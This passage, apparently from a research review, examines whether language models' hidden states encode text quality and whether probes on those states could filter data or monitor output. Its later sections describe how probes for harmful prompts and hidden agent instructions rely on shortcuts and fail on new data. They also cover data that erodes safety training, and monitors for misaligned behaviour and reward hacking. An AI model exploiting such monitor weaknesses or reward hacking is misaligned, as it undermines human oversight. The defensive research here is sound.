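*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) finds a weak relation in the other direction. It compares scores from a model trained on experts' preferences with how much the preceding text raises a continuation's probability. The average correlation was −0.106 for human writing and −0.076 for model writing. Neither result justifies using predictability in place of a grade.

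### Grades for school essays

In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for essay grades inside six open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used student essays from ASAP and ASAP++, written for eight assignments. Human raters had graded each essay overall and on traits such as organisation, word choice and sentence fluency.

The model read the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate the essay from a given perspective. Chi and colleagues saved the output of every attention head at the last token and fitted a linear probe to each. They trained the probes on seven assignments and tested them on the eighth, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning what a good answer to one assignment contains.

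They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*ᵢⱼ / Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*ᵢⱼ

where *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of essays with human grade *i* and predicted grade *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The best model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.654, with results for single assignments between 0.521 and 0.718. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 0.622. The best of six purpose-built essay graders had reached 0.597.

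That comparison is biased in the probes' favor, because Chi and colleagues reported whichever of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads did best on the test essays. They acknowledge that they therefore can't claim to have beaten the earlier systems. They also report no baseline for length, an obvious confounder in essay grading.

One of their experiments comes close to separating reading from grading. They removed parts of the input to Llama-2-7B and fitted the probes again.

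| Input | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Assignment, essay and instruction to evaluate | 0.652 |
| Essay and instruction | 0.576 |
| Assignment and essay | 0.541 |
| Essay alone | 0.527 |

So the model has a good deal of information about the grade after only reading the essay. But the head's score of 0.527 is below the weakest purpose-built grader's 0.543, even though the head was chosen on the test set.

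The drop has two possible explanations. The instruction may cause the model to compute a judgement that it wouldn't otherwise compute, or it may only give the model a place to collect information that was spread over the essay. Without the instruction, the last token is part of the essay, and the hidden state there is mainly used to predict the next token. Averaging the hidden states over the whole essay would help tell these explanations apart.

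Chi and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer, which did worse (0.554 for Qwen3-8B). They take this as a sign that the models encode the traits linearly. But a probe with a hidden layer can closely imitate a linear one, so these probes probably did worse because they overfit the training assignments.

### Four criteria for a summary

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, studied two instruction-tuned models with about 27 billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The models graded 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, a benchmark in which three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

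- coherence: whether the sentences build on each other;
- consistency: whether the source article supports every claim;
- fluency: whether individual sentences are well formed;
- relevance: whether the summary keeps the important content.

For each criterion, the model received a definition, a rubric, the summary and, except when grading fluency, the article. Its stated score was a rounded average of the grades 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gave each grade. The team recorded the hidden state at the token just before the grade and used published sparse autoencoders to break it into features.

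They called a feature selective if it was active unusually often on summaries the experts had rated well, or on ones they had rated badly. If *p* is the share of a feature's activations that fall on good summaries, and π is the share of all summaries that are good, the effect size is

*h* = 2 (arcsin √*p* − arcsin √π)

A feature qualified if its |*h*| was above 0.2 and it passed a significance test. At layer 53, near the end of both models, 42 to 87 features per criterion qualified in Gemma 3 and 44 to 75 in Qwen 3.5. Shuffling the experts' ratings among the summaries left only a handful. In Gemma 3, the qualifying features are clearly concentrated in later layers. For coherence, there were 0 at layer 16, 3 at layer 31, 64 at layer 40 and 74 at layer 53. The pattern in Qwen 3.5 is uneven, with a dip at layer 40.

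The team then trained linear probes on the selective features, using 1,280 summaries, and tested them on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts' median rating, measured by Krippendorff's α, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The last column shows the average agreement between each expert and the median of the other two.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, stated score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, stated score | Qwen 3.5, probe | Expert against experts |
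|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 | 0.571 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 | 0.416 |

The probe beat the stated score in seven of eight cases, though the two margins for relevance are within the noise. A probe using 13 surface features, including length, punctuation and capital letters, reached 0.138 at best.

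The negative figures for fluency reflect a difference in how the models and experts used the scale, not a preference for badly written summaries. The experts gave 86% of summaries a 5 for fluency, while the models scored them much lower, perhaps because the rubric penalised formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. The models still agreed somewhat with the experts on which summaries were more fluent, since both models' scores had a positive rank correlation with the experts' before rounding (0.251 and 0.299).

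A probe trained on expert ratings learns the experts' scale, which the model was never given. Haldar and colleagues therefore also fitted a predictor from the model's probabilities for the five digits to the expert ratings. Agreement on fluency rose to 0.380 for Gemma 3 and 0.392 for Qwen 3.5, closing 82% and 71% of the gap between the stated score and the probe. The fair estimate of what the hidden states add on fluency is therefore about 0.2.

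A few dozen features are enough to predict the ratings, but other features also carry this information. For coherence in Gemma 3, a probe on the 72 active features that failed the selectivity test still reached 0.622, well above the stated score.

It is also unclear what the selective features respond to. Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 3's features are mostly unrelated to evaluation, and the largest identifiable group concerns numbers. Such labels are unreliable, so this may mean little. But the model was about to write a digit when the team recorded its state, so some of these features may encode the grade it was going to give.

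More features marked bad summaries than good ones in seven of the eight cases. Class sizes explain much of this result, so it is weak evidence that models represent quality mainly as the absence of flaws. Because over 90% of summaries were rated fluent, a feature for merit can reach an *h* of at most 0.62, while a feature for flaws can reach −2.52. On coherence, where the two groups were almost equal in size, Gemma 3 had only slightly more features for flaws than for merits, and Qwen 3.5 had more for merits.

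### Verdicts on pairs of answers

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found larger gaps between hidden states and outputs when models choose the better of two answers. Of its 64 open models, 50 judged pairs of answers from eight benchmarks with human preference labels. In one of these benchmarks, the adversarial part of LLMBar, the answer that looks better is actually worse.

The table shows the share of pairs on which each of three methods agreed with people, for five of the benchmarks. "Verdict" averages the judge's answers over both orders of each pair, which cancels any preference for the first or second position. "Length alone" is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two texts being compared.

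| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

On LLMBar, the verdicts were right less than half the time, while the probe was right 85% of the time. Much of the probe's accuracy comes from length, because a probe that learns to prefer the shorter answer is right on about 80% of these pairs. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface properties, the probe reached 0.686, compared with 0.507 for shuffled labels. The 0.686 result is the better estimate of what the models encode about these answers beyond surface properties.

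The probe's gain over the raw verdict disappears where length is uninformative. Across all eight benchmarks, that gain had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the length classifier. Judges seem to leave information unused mainly on tests where a superficial cue leads to wrong verdicts.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the hidden states of 41 judges. Removing a direction for length eliminated the judges' length bias but didn't change how often they agreed with people. If the bias had been masking a sound judgement, we would expect removing it to improve the verdicts. The researchers say they have shown that preferences can be decoded and that internal components influence the verdict, but not that the judges use the decoded signal to reach it.

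Hidden states gave no advantage in two further tests, where the judges graded one answer at a time against a rubric. The probe's correlation with human grades was 0.017 higher than the stated score's in one test and 0.053 lower in the other.

This seems to contradict the SummEval results, which also come from grading one text at a time. The measures may explain part of the difference, if the correlation in the rubric tests depends mainly on the order of the grades. Uniformly harsh grading would not lower such a correlation, but it lowers α a lot. The rubric tests also had only 80 human grades each, against 1,280 for the SummEval probes, so a probe had much less data to learn from.

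### Small models as graders

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluating a text takes less capacity than generating one, so small models may contain good judgements that their written output can't express. The paper calls the method based on this idea Representation-as-a-Judge.

A Llama model answered questions from two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH) and a science benchmark (GPQA). DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, graded each answer from 1 to 5 on semantic consistency, logicality, informativeness, fluency and factuality. Four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then received the same grading prompts, and the team fitted probes to predict DeepSeek's grades from the four models' hidden states.

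On the five-point scale, the probes had F1 scores of 36 to 65%, while the small models' written grades scored 6 to 49%. When separating grades of 4 and 5 from the rest, the probes scored 64 to 96%. In a typical case, logicality in MATH, the written grades of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 15%, while a probe of the same model scored 59%.

Some of these figures are based on very little data, because the team balanced the five grades by cutting each down to the size of the rarest. For fluency on GSM8K, the rarest grade occurred 17 times, which left 85 answers. The team used a fifth of those for testing.

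More importantly, the probes transferred badly between the two mathematics benchmarks. When the team trained them on one and tested them on the other, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model, F1 fell to between 10 and 28% on the five-point scale, where uniform guessing on balanced grades would get about 20%. For high against low grades, it fell to between 24 and 63%, compared with 72 to 93% on the original benchmarks. Probes that do this badly on a second set of school mathematics problems have not learned a general notion of a good answer, although Li and colleagues describe the high-low results as robust.

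### Do hidden states know more than the output?

In one sense they must, because a model computes its output from its hidden states, and the output can't contain information about a text that those states, taken together, lack. Researchers dispute whether a simple probe can extract noticeably more information from the hidden states than asking the model a well-designed question can.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested this for factual correctness. They took 50 multiple-choice questions and appended each possible answer in turn. They then calculated the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers:

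*d* = average over questions of [ *h*(right answer) − mean *h*(wrong answers) ]

To answer a new question, they picked the option whose hidden state lay furthest along *d*. Across five models, this was 9.7 to 32 percentage points more accurate than using the models' own probabilities on ARC-Challenge science questions. The gains were 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

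These gains depend on how one reads the model's own answer. Armstrong and colleagues measured the probability of each answer's text after the question, without showing the model the alternatives. Their baseline therefore doesn't rule out that some of the apparent hidden knowledge only reflects a poor way of asking. That would be the case if the model chose correctly much more often when given lettered options and asked for a letter.

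The gap was widest on TruthfulQA, where the models' own probabilities picked the right answer only 29 to 40% of the time. The models may be repeating misconceptions that their hidden states distinguish from the truth. The direction may also reflect how the test's true answers are worded, for example if they tend to be more cautious.

The method didn't help with free-form answers. A model wrote five answers to each question in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. Using the direction for science questions to choose among them gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the answers having a different format from those they used to find the direction.

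Two other studies of correctness found much smaller gains:

- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct at most about 3 percentage points better than properties of the question did. Its explanation is that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to an error detector that already used the model's outputs. The AUC rose by 0.0016 to 0.0596.

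*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a clearer advantage for hidden states when estimating economic statistics. Linear models fitted to those states with a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates than the language model's written answers, particularly for less common statistics.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on which model output the probes are compared with. A model grading fluency from 1 to 5 has to match someone else's scale, and a model choosing between two answers can be misled by cues such as length. Probes improve most on the output when it has a problem like these. The studies of correctness didn't test writing quality, so their small gains aren't evidence against internal signals for it.

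A study claiming such signals should still compare them with the best way of asking the model for a verdict. Haldar and colleagues partly did this by refitting the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried a majority vote over five verdicts and a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position. The probe beat every such fix by 17 to 21 percentage points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but had almost no advantage on JudgeBench.

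### One direction or several?

Haldar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a single notion of quality for all four criteria. They split the training summaries in half, selected features separately using each half, and measured how much of the smaller feature set also appeared in the other.

| Overlap between the two halves | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same criterion | 0.86 | 0.83 |
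| Different criteria | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Different criteria, minus overlap expected by chance | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The criteria share some features but differ in many. If the model had only one notion of quality, the first two rows would be about equal. A probe on the features for one criterion also predicted that criterion's ratings slightly better than a probe on the features for all four together.

The essay study seems to support a single direction. Chi and colleagues calculated a direction for each trait and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For five of the eight assignments, the average similarity between traits was above 0.8 in all three models. For the other three assignments, it ranged from about 0.6 to above 0.85.

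A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose every trait's direction combines a shared part *g* with a part *u* of its own, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other:

*d*ᵢ = *a g* + *b u*ᵢ, with *a*² + *b*² = 1

The cosine between any two trait directions is then *a*². A value of 0.8 would mean that the shared part makes up 80% of each direction's squared length. But raters tend to give an essay similar grades across traits, and an essay with good organisation usually has good sentences. Directions fitted to such grades will be similar even if the model represents the traits separately. Chi and colleagues also used the attention head that predicted all traits best on average, which favours heads where one direction predicts every trait.

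The directions for different kinds of task have little in common. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA had cosines of at most 0.31, and usually below 0.17. The direction for science questions made models 11 to 27 percentage points worse at choosing a natural continuation of a passage.

The evidence is against a universal quality direction. Within one kind of text, a model may have something like a general judgement of quality, along with more specific ones. A direction fitted to a mixed score such as FineWeb-Edu's would combine these in one particular way, and another filter would need a different combination.

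### What graders and filters reward

| Study | Texts | Target | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Student essays | Overall grade and traits | Human raters |
| Haldar and colleagues | News summaries | Four criteria | Three experts |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Pairs of answers | Preferred answer | People |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics and science answers | Five aspects | DeepSeek-V3 |
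| Armstrong and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | Correctness | Answer keys |
| Fan and colleagues | Web pages that passed a filter | Educational score | FineWeb-Edu's classifier |

Only the last row concerns a pretraining filter's score. None of the grading studies ran such a filter on its texts, and Fan and colleagues had no human grades to compare with their probes. So there is no direct test of whether a probe for coherence or essay grades would also predict which texts a filter keeps.

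Two of the four SummEval criteria, consistency and relevance, describe how a summary relates to its source article, so they don't apply to ordinary web pages, which have no source article. The other two, fluency and coherence, are closer to what Nvidia's annotators were looking for and to QuRating's criterion of writing style. But selecting pages for writing style did little to improve the task performance of Wettig and colleagues' models, so an excellent internal measure of fluency could still be a poor guide to useful training data. Their most useful criterion, educational value, has no counterpart in SummEval.

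The texts differ as well, since none of the collections was built to contain spam. One SummEval summary does end with website boilerplate, "click here for all the latest arsenal news news". Experts gave it 1 for coherence and 3 for fluency, but the summary was also factually wrong, so the grades don't isolate the effect of the boilerplate.

A probing study may use "quality" to mean something other than good writing. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) describes a linear probe for a "quality signal" that separates human-written text from machine-translated text. The probe's labels record only where each text came from.

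Grading and filtering are most closely connected through the filters' labels. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and Ask-LLM both start from a prompted model's stated judgement, so, as in grading, the model may use the scale badly or follow a misleading cue.

A researcher could test this directly by giving a model the same web pages twice, once as plain text and once with FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt, and fitting a probe to the educational score in each condition. To keep the comparison fair, both probes would use hidden states averaged over the page's own tokens. The prompt would have to come before the page, since otherwise it couldn't affect those hidden states. If the probe fitted to pages with the prompt also worked on the plain pages, the model would carry much the same signal whether or not it was asked for a grade.

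## Could an internal quality signal serve as a monitor or a filter?

A developer could use an internal quality signal to choose pretraining text, to flag poor documents that a deployed model retrieves, or to notice when a model's own writing gets worse. Other methods can already do all of these jobs. FastText takes far less compute than any language model, and a prompted judge needs no access to hidden states, so a probe is worth building only if it takes less compute or is more accurate than these methods. How much compute a probe adds depends mainly on whether a model would be processing the text anyway.

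### What a score costs

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, and about six for each token it trains on. FastText only looks up and adds vectors, which takes about 200 additions per token if each vector has 100 numbers.

Suppose a developer keeps one token in ten and trains a 32-billion-parameter model on what remains. Each token kept then requires scoring ten tokens.

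| Scorer | Operations per token scored | Scoring cost as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | About 200 | Negligible |
| Probe on a 224-million-parameter model | 450 million | 2% |
| Probe on a 9-billion-parameter model | 18 billion | 94% |
| Prompted judge with 9 billion parameters | 18 billion, plus the prompt | Over 94% |

A probe on a middle layer would take half the compute of the full model, because the later layers needn't run. Apart from that, a probe saves little compared with a judge of the same size that only answers yes or no. For scoring a whole corpus, using a much smaller model would save more.

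The model in training could also score its own data. *ICLHerd* (2026), which proposes a method for selecting training data, lists that model's hidden states among the representations that selection methods use. But the model would have to read a page before rejecting it, and reading takes 2 of the 6 operations per parameter needed to train on each token. If it rejected nine pages in ten, each token kept would take 10 × 2 + 4 = 24 operations per parameter. Scoring data this way could make sense as a light final pass, but not as the main filter. It would also have to beat hidden-state similarity and random selection, both of which *ICLHerd* describes as strong baselines.

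In deployment, a probe adds less computation than fastText or a judge, because a model that answers a question using a retrieved page already computes hidden states for that page. A linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers adds about 8,000 operations for the whole page, which is less than fastText needs for 100 words. A judge would have to read the page again with its own prompt. The probe has the same advantage on text the model writes itself. However, the probe scores a retrieved page only after the model has read it, so if the score is bad, the developer has to remove the page and run the model again.

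### Filtering text with internal labels

To avoid the cost of rating text with a large model, developers usually train a small model to imitate its ratings, as FineWeb-Edu's developers did. *From Data to Device* (2026) uses the same method for a German language model with 2.7 billion parameters.

The labels can also come from a model's internal features, as Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, showed. This is the nearest working case of an internal signal filtering pretraining data, although the target was medical content instead of low quality. They wanted to keep a model from learning medicine without harming its knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They built their classifier as follows:

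1. Take a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 features. One Claude model describes each feature and another picks out the medical ones. Dropping features with unreliable descriptions leaves 600.
2. Label a token as medical if at least two of these features are active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average.
3. Extend the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature is active, and repeat until nothing changes. This way the label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
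4. Fit a linear probe to these labels, using the hidden states of much smaller models and 8.2 million tokens.

The smaller models came in pairs, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because whether a word like "virus" belongs to medicine or computing can depend on the text on either side of it. The 224-million-parameter version reached an F1 score of 0.894 on FineWeb-Edu pages, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. Rathi and Radford did not run the sparse autoencoder over the whole corpus because running a 9-billion-parameter model on that much text would have taken too much compute, and because sparse autoencoders are worse detectors than simple probes.

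They then trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu without the tokens the classifier flagged. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's loss on medical text with about a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about a 30th of the computation.

Filtering by token could work well for boilerplate. With one score for the whole page, a developer has to keep or drop a good article together with the cookie notice underneath it, while token scores would let the developer remove only the notice. Token filtering suits spam less well. The tile page is spam because the page as a whole is repetitive and uninformative, so there is no single word to remove.

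### What bad labels cost

Rathi and Radford also tested how much labelling errors matter by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and a share *r* of its labels is flipped, the error rate is

error = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

Their best classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. When the error rate was low, small increases made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less and less effect. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removed more tokens, and training larger models, but this also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

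Random errors would probably do less harm to a quality filter than to one meant to remove medical content. A model may pick up a medical fact from the few passages a filter misses, but a few missed spam pages shouldn't teach it much. However, errors in quality labels are rarely random. A judge that overrates encyclopedic style does so on every page written that way, and a probe trained on its labels will learn that bias as part of the target.

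In another, less encouraging experiment, they trained a probe on the 224-million-parameter model using labels from a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model. The probe was better than the classifier on single tokens but consistently worse on whole documents. Quality labels nearly always apply to whole documents, so we can't assume that a probe on a better model will correct a weak labeller's mistakes. This was one experiment on medical text, though, and a document-level probe trained on labels from Claude Sonnet 4 reached a high F1 score of 0.941.

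### Ranking examples along a direction

Given a suitable direction in the hidden states, a developer can rank training examples without training a separate classifier. Anthropic proposed this kind of screening in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as a tendency to flatter. *DataShield* (2026) uses a closely related method to find harmless-looking examples that would weaken a model's safety training. It scores each pair of prompt and answer by

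risk = ( average *h*(answer tokens) − *h*(last prompt token) ) · *v*

where *v* is a direction for compliance with requests. The subtraction is there because some prompts invite a compliant answer anyway. Comparing each answer with the one the model itself would have written would cost too much on a large data set, so *DataShield* uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt as a substitute.

The researchers then fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on examples from each end of the ranking. Attacks succeeded much more often after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones left the models' safety intact. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it measures how the selected text affects a model trained on it.

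The equivalent test for quality would be to pretrain small models on pages from either end of a quality direction and compare their benchmark scores. However, a web page has no prompt, so there is no obvious baseline to subtract from its score along that direction, and the score would include any effect of the page's topic.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector can look accurate and still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 documents are spam, and that a detector catches 95% of the spam and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. It flags 95 of the 100 spam documents and 198 of the 9,900 others, so only 95 of 293 flagged documents, or 32%, are spam. In general,

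share of flagged documents that are spam = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of spam, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate.

| Spam in the collection | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged documents that are spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 34% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 10% | 95% | 2% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 5% |

Perfect detection would hardly help, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would help a great deal.

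False alarms matter surprisingly little when filtering pretraining data. Pipelines routinely discard over 90% of the text they start with, so losing another 2% of the good pages does little harm, unless those pages are mostly in one dialect or on one subject. A developer can also repair a doubtful page instead of deleting it, as *From Data to Device* describes doing by rephrasing German pages that came close to high educational quality. The paper also reports that a model trained on rejected text did worst but still learned something, so even correct rejections remove some useful text.

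False alarms matter more for retrieved documents. A model may answer from only a few pages, and one of them may be the only page with the right information. Moving a flagged page down the list would be safer than removing it.

A developer could use the detector above to monitor a model's own output for a decline in quality, even though the detector is wrong about two in three of the answers it flags. Suppose the share of poor answers doubles from 1% to 2%. The share of flagged answers then rises from 2.9% to 3.9%. Samples of 10,000 answers from before and after would show this clearly, since the difference is more than three times its standard error.

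But this works only if the probe's false-alarm rate stays the same on unfamiliar text. If users start asking different kinds of questions and false alarms rise from 2% to 3%, the share of flagged answers also rises to 3.9%, even though the answers are as good as before.

### How probes fail on new data

That stability can break down badly in probes for malicious prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of seven models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same collections. But on two other collections of harmful requests, the accuracy of one probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 99.4% to 0.5% and 0.4%. It still got 94.6% of a new set of ordinary prompts right, because it labelled nearly everything as harmless.

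A badly placed threshold may partly explain figures this low. Turki and colleagues' Nordic quality classifier had this problem, since its ranking carried over to French but its cut-off did not. Wang and colleagues report accuracy on new collections but not how well the classifiers ranked the requests, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the threshold.

In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers recognised only 8 to 37% of the new requests as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded these requests, they recognised 83 to 100%. The classifiers had learned how harmful requests in their training data were phrased. They had also learned individual words, and wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such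 as how to kill a Python process.

A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original datasets, usually scoring over 95%. The probes' high accuracy on those datasets is therefore not good evidence that they detected harmfulness.

More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 collections of malicious and benign prompts, 105,000 examples in total. In ordinary cross-validation, where every collection contributes to both training and testing, a linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when the probe was tested on a collection left out of training. For three other models, it fell from above 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

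The probe's performance on individual collections was erratic. One collection contains malicious instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads, and the probe caught 98.9% of them with the Llama model and none with the smallest Qwen model. An average over many collections would therefore be a poor guide to how a probe will do on a new one.

To find shortcuts, Fomin trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features and checked how each feature's weight changed when a collection was left out:

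*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of *w*ⱼ(without collection *i*) / *w*ⱼ(all collections)

A value near 1 means the feature is equally useful whichever collection is missing, while a value near zero or below means its usefulness depended on one collection. If features below 0.5 are counted as shortcuts, they made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama and 44% in Gemma 3. Other cut-offs give anything from 14 to 56%.

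Removing the shortcut features from the Llama classifier barely changed its AUC, because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies also failed, changing accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. The largest drop came from removing the 16 directions that best identified which collection a prompt came from. Removing random directions made almost no difference, so the probe must have been getting useful information from the same directions that identified the source.

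Prompted judges also have problems. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the probe caught 68% of instructions hidden in outside content, while the same Llama model acting as a judge caught 46%. Rewording the judge's prompt moved its detection rate from 11% to 93% and its false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The judge did better on openly harmful requests, catching 86%, compared with 65% for the probe at a slightly lower false-alarm rate. A probe that fails badly on new data can therefore still be the better detector for some targets.

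### Topic and format as shortcuts for quality

Quality probes are likely to have the same weakness. Fomin could identify which collection a prompt came from using sparse autoencoder features, with 96.6% accuracy. If a researcher took spam from one source and good writing from another, a probe could likewise separate them by source instead of quality.

Using one crawl and one filter's scores avoids that mistake, but a probe could still do well on a random sample of web pages by relying almost entirely on topic and format. Both are useful for a language model to represent, and *Organize the Web* found that they account for much of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter.

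How much this matters depends on the use:

| Use | What the signal must detect | Effect of relying on topic and format |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining text | Pages that improve the trained model | Perhaps little, since much of the filter's benefit comes from them |
| Flagging retrieved documents | Poor pages among several on the same subject | Severe, since the candidates hardly differ in topic |
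| Flagging decline in a model's output | A change in quality for the same kind of request | False alarms when users ask for different things |

For example, a search for basalt tiles returns mostly pages on that topic, many of them sales pages. A useful filter would separate a keyword-stuffed page from the page of an honest shop that explains which tiles resist frost. That requires a signal that can distinguish quality within one topic and format, and this is the kind of signal with the least evidence that it exists.

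Some quality classifiers transfer well. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained a classifier only on English examples and used it to select text in English and 20 other languages. Billion-parameter models trained on the selected text did significantly better than models trained on text that no such classifier had filtered. Training the classifier on more languages helped only slightly. This shows that a classifier on frozen embeddings can work on unfamiliar text. But a Portuguese science explainer has the same topic and format as an English one, so a classifier that relied entirely on topic and format could transfer just as well.

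The bomb and bread experiment suggests a better test. A researcher could keep the layout and sales tone of the tile page but replace its repeated phrases with information about frost, thickness and cleaning, then remove the content from the encyclopedic paragraph while keeping its tone. The probe's ranking of the two pages should reverse if it tracks quality and stay the same if it tracks format.

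A model's training data may limit what it can flag. Rathi and Radford fitted probes to the models they had trained without medical text. These probes separated medical from other tokens almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models were distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar text. A model trained on a heavily filtered corpus might likewise distinguish spam as unfamiliar without being able to grade it. Spam might not even be unfamiliar to the model, because spam pages use ordinary words that appear many times in other contexts in its training data.

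### Monitors already in use

Anthropic already runs monitors that depend on reading hidden states. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, discusses AI monitoring in general in its *Technical primer* (2026) and writes that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

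Anthropic's work is meant to catch misaligned behaviour. Lindsey argues that monitoring hidden states has become more urgent because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss something important. This argument is much weaker for quality, because if a model's prose gets worse, a person or a judge can see the decline in the text. The main advantage of an internal quality signal is therefore that it takes little compute.

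This rules out more elaborate tools, such as the natural language autoencoders from the section on internal features. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they produce hundreds of tokens for every state they read, so describing every state in a 1,000-token answer would take hundreds of thousands of tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, and treats the descriptions as leads that need checking by other methods.

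The descriptions can still help find bad training data after a model has trained on it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. A developer could investigate a decline in writing quality the same way, starting from a few bad answers instead of reading all the training data.

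Probes are a more plausible choice for constant monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is the closest case to watching a model's own output. It reports probes that detect reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by cheating on a test. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Reward hacking is also a more clear-cut target than a gradual decline in writing.

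A developer without labelled examples could start with single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by looking at what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for spam or poor writing.

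A probe and a judge can also work together. In the example with 1% spam, the probe flags 293 of 10,000 documents, and a judge could then read only those, which cuts its work by 97%. If the judge had the same error rates as the probe and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would confirm 90 of the 95 spam documents and only 4 of the 198 false alarms, so about 96% of the documents that both flagged would be spam. That independence is doubtful, because if both methods mistake a sales tone for spam, the judge will confirm many of the probe's false alarms.

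## Can quality scores be gamed as search rankings were?

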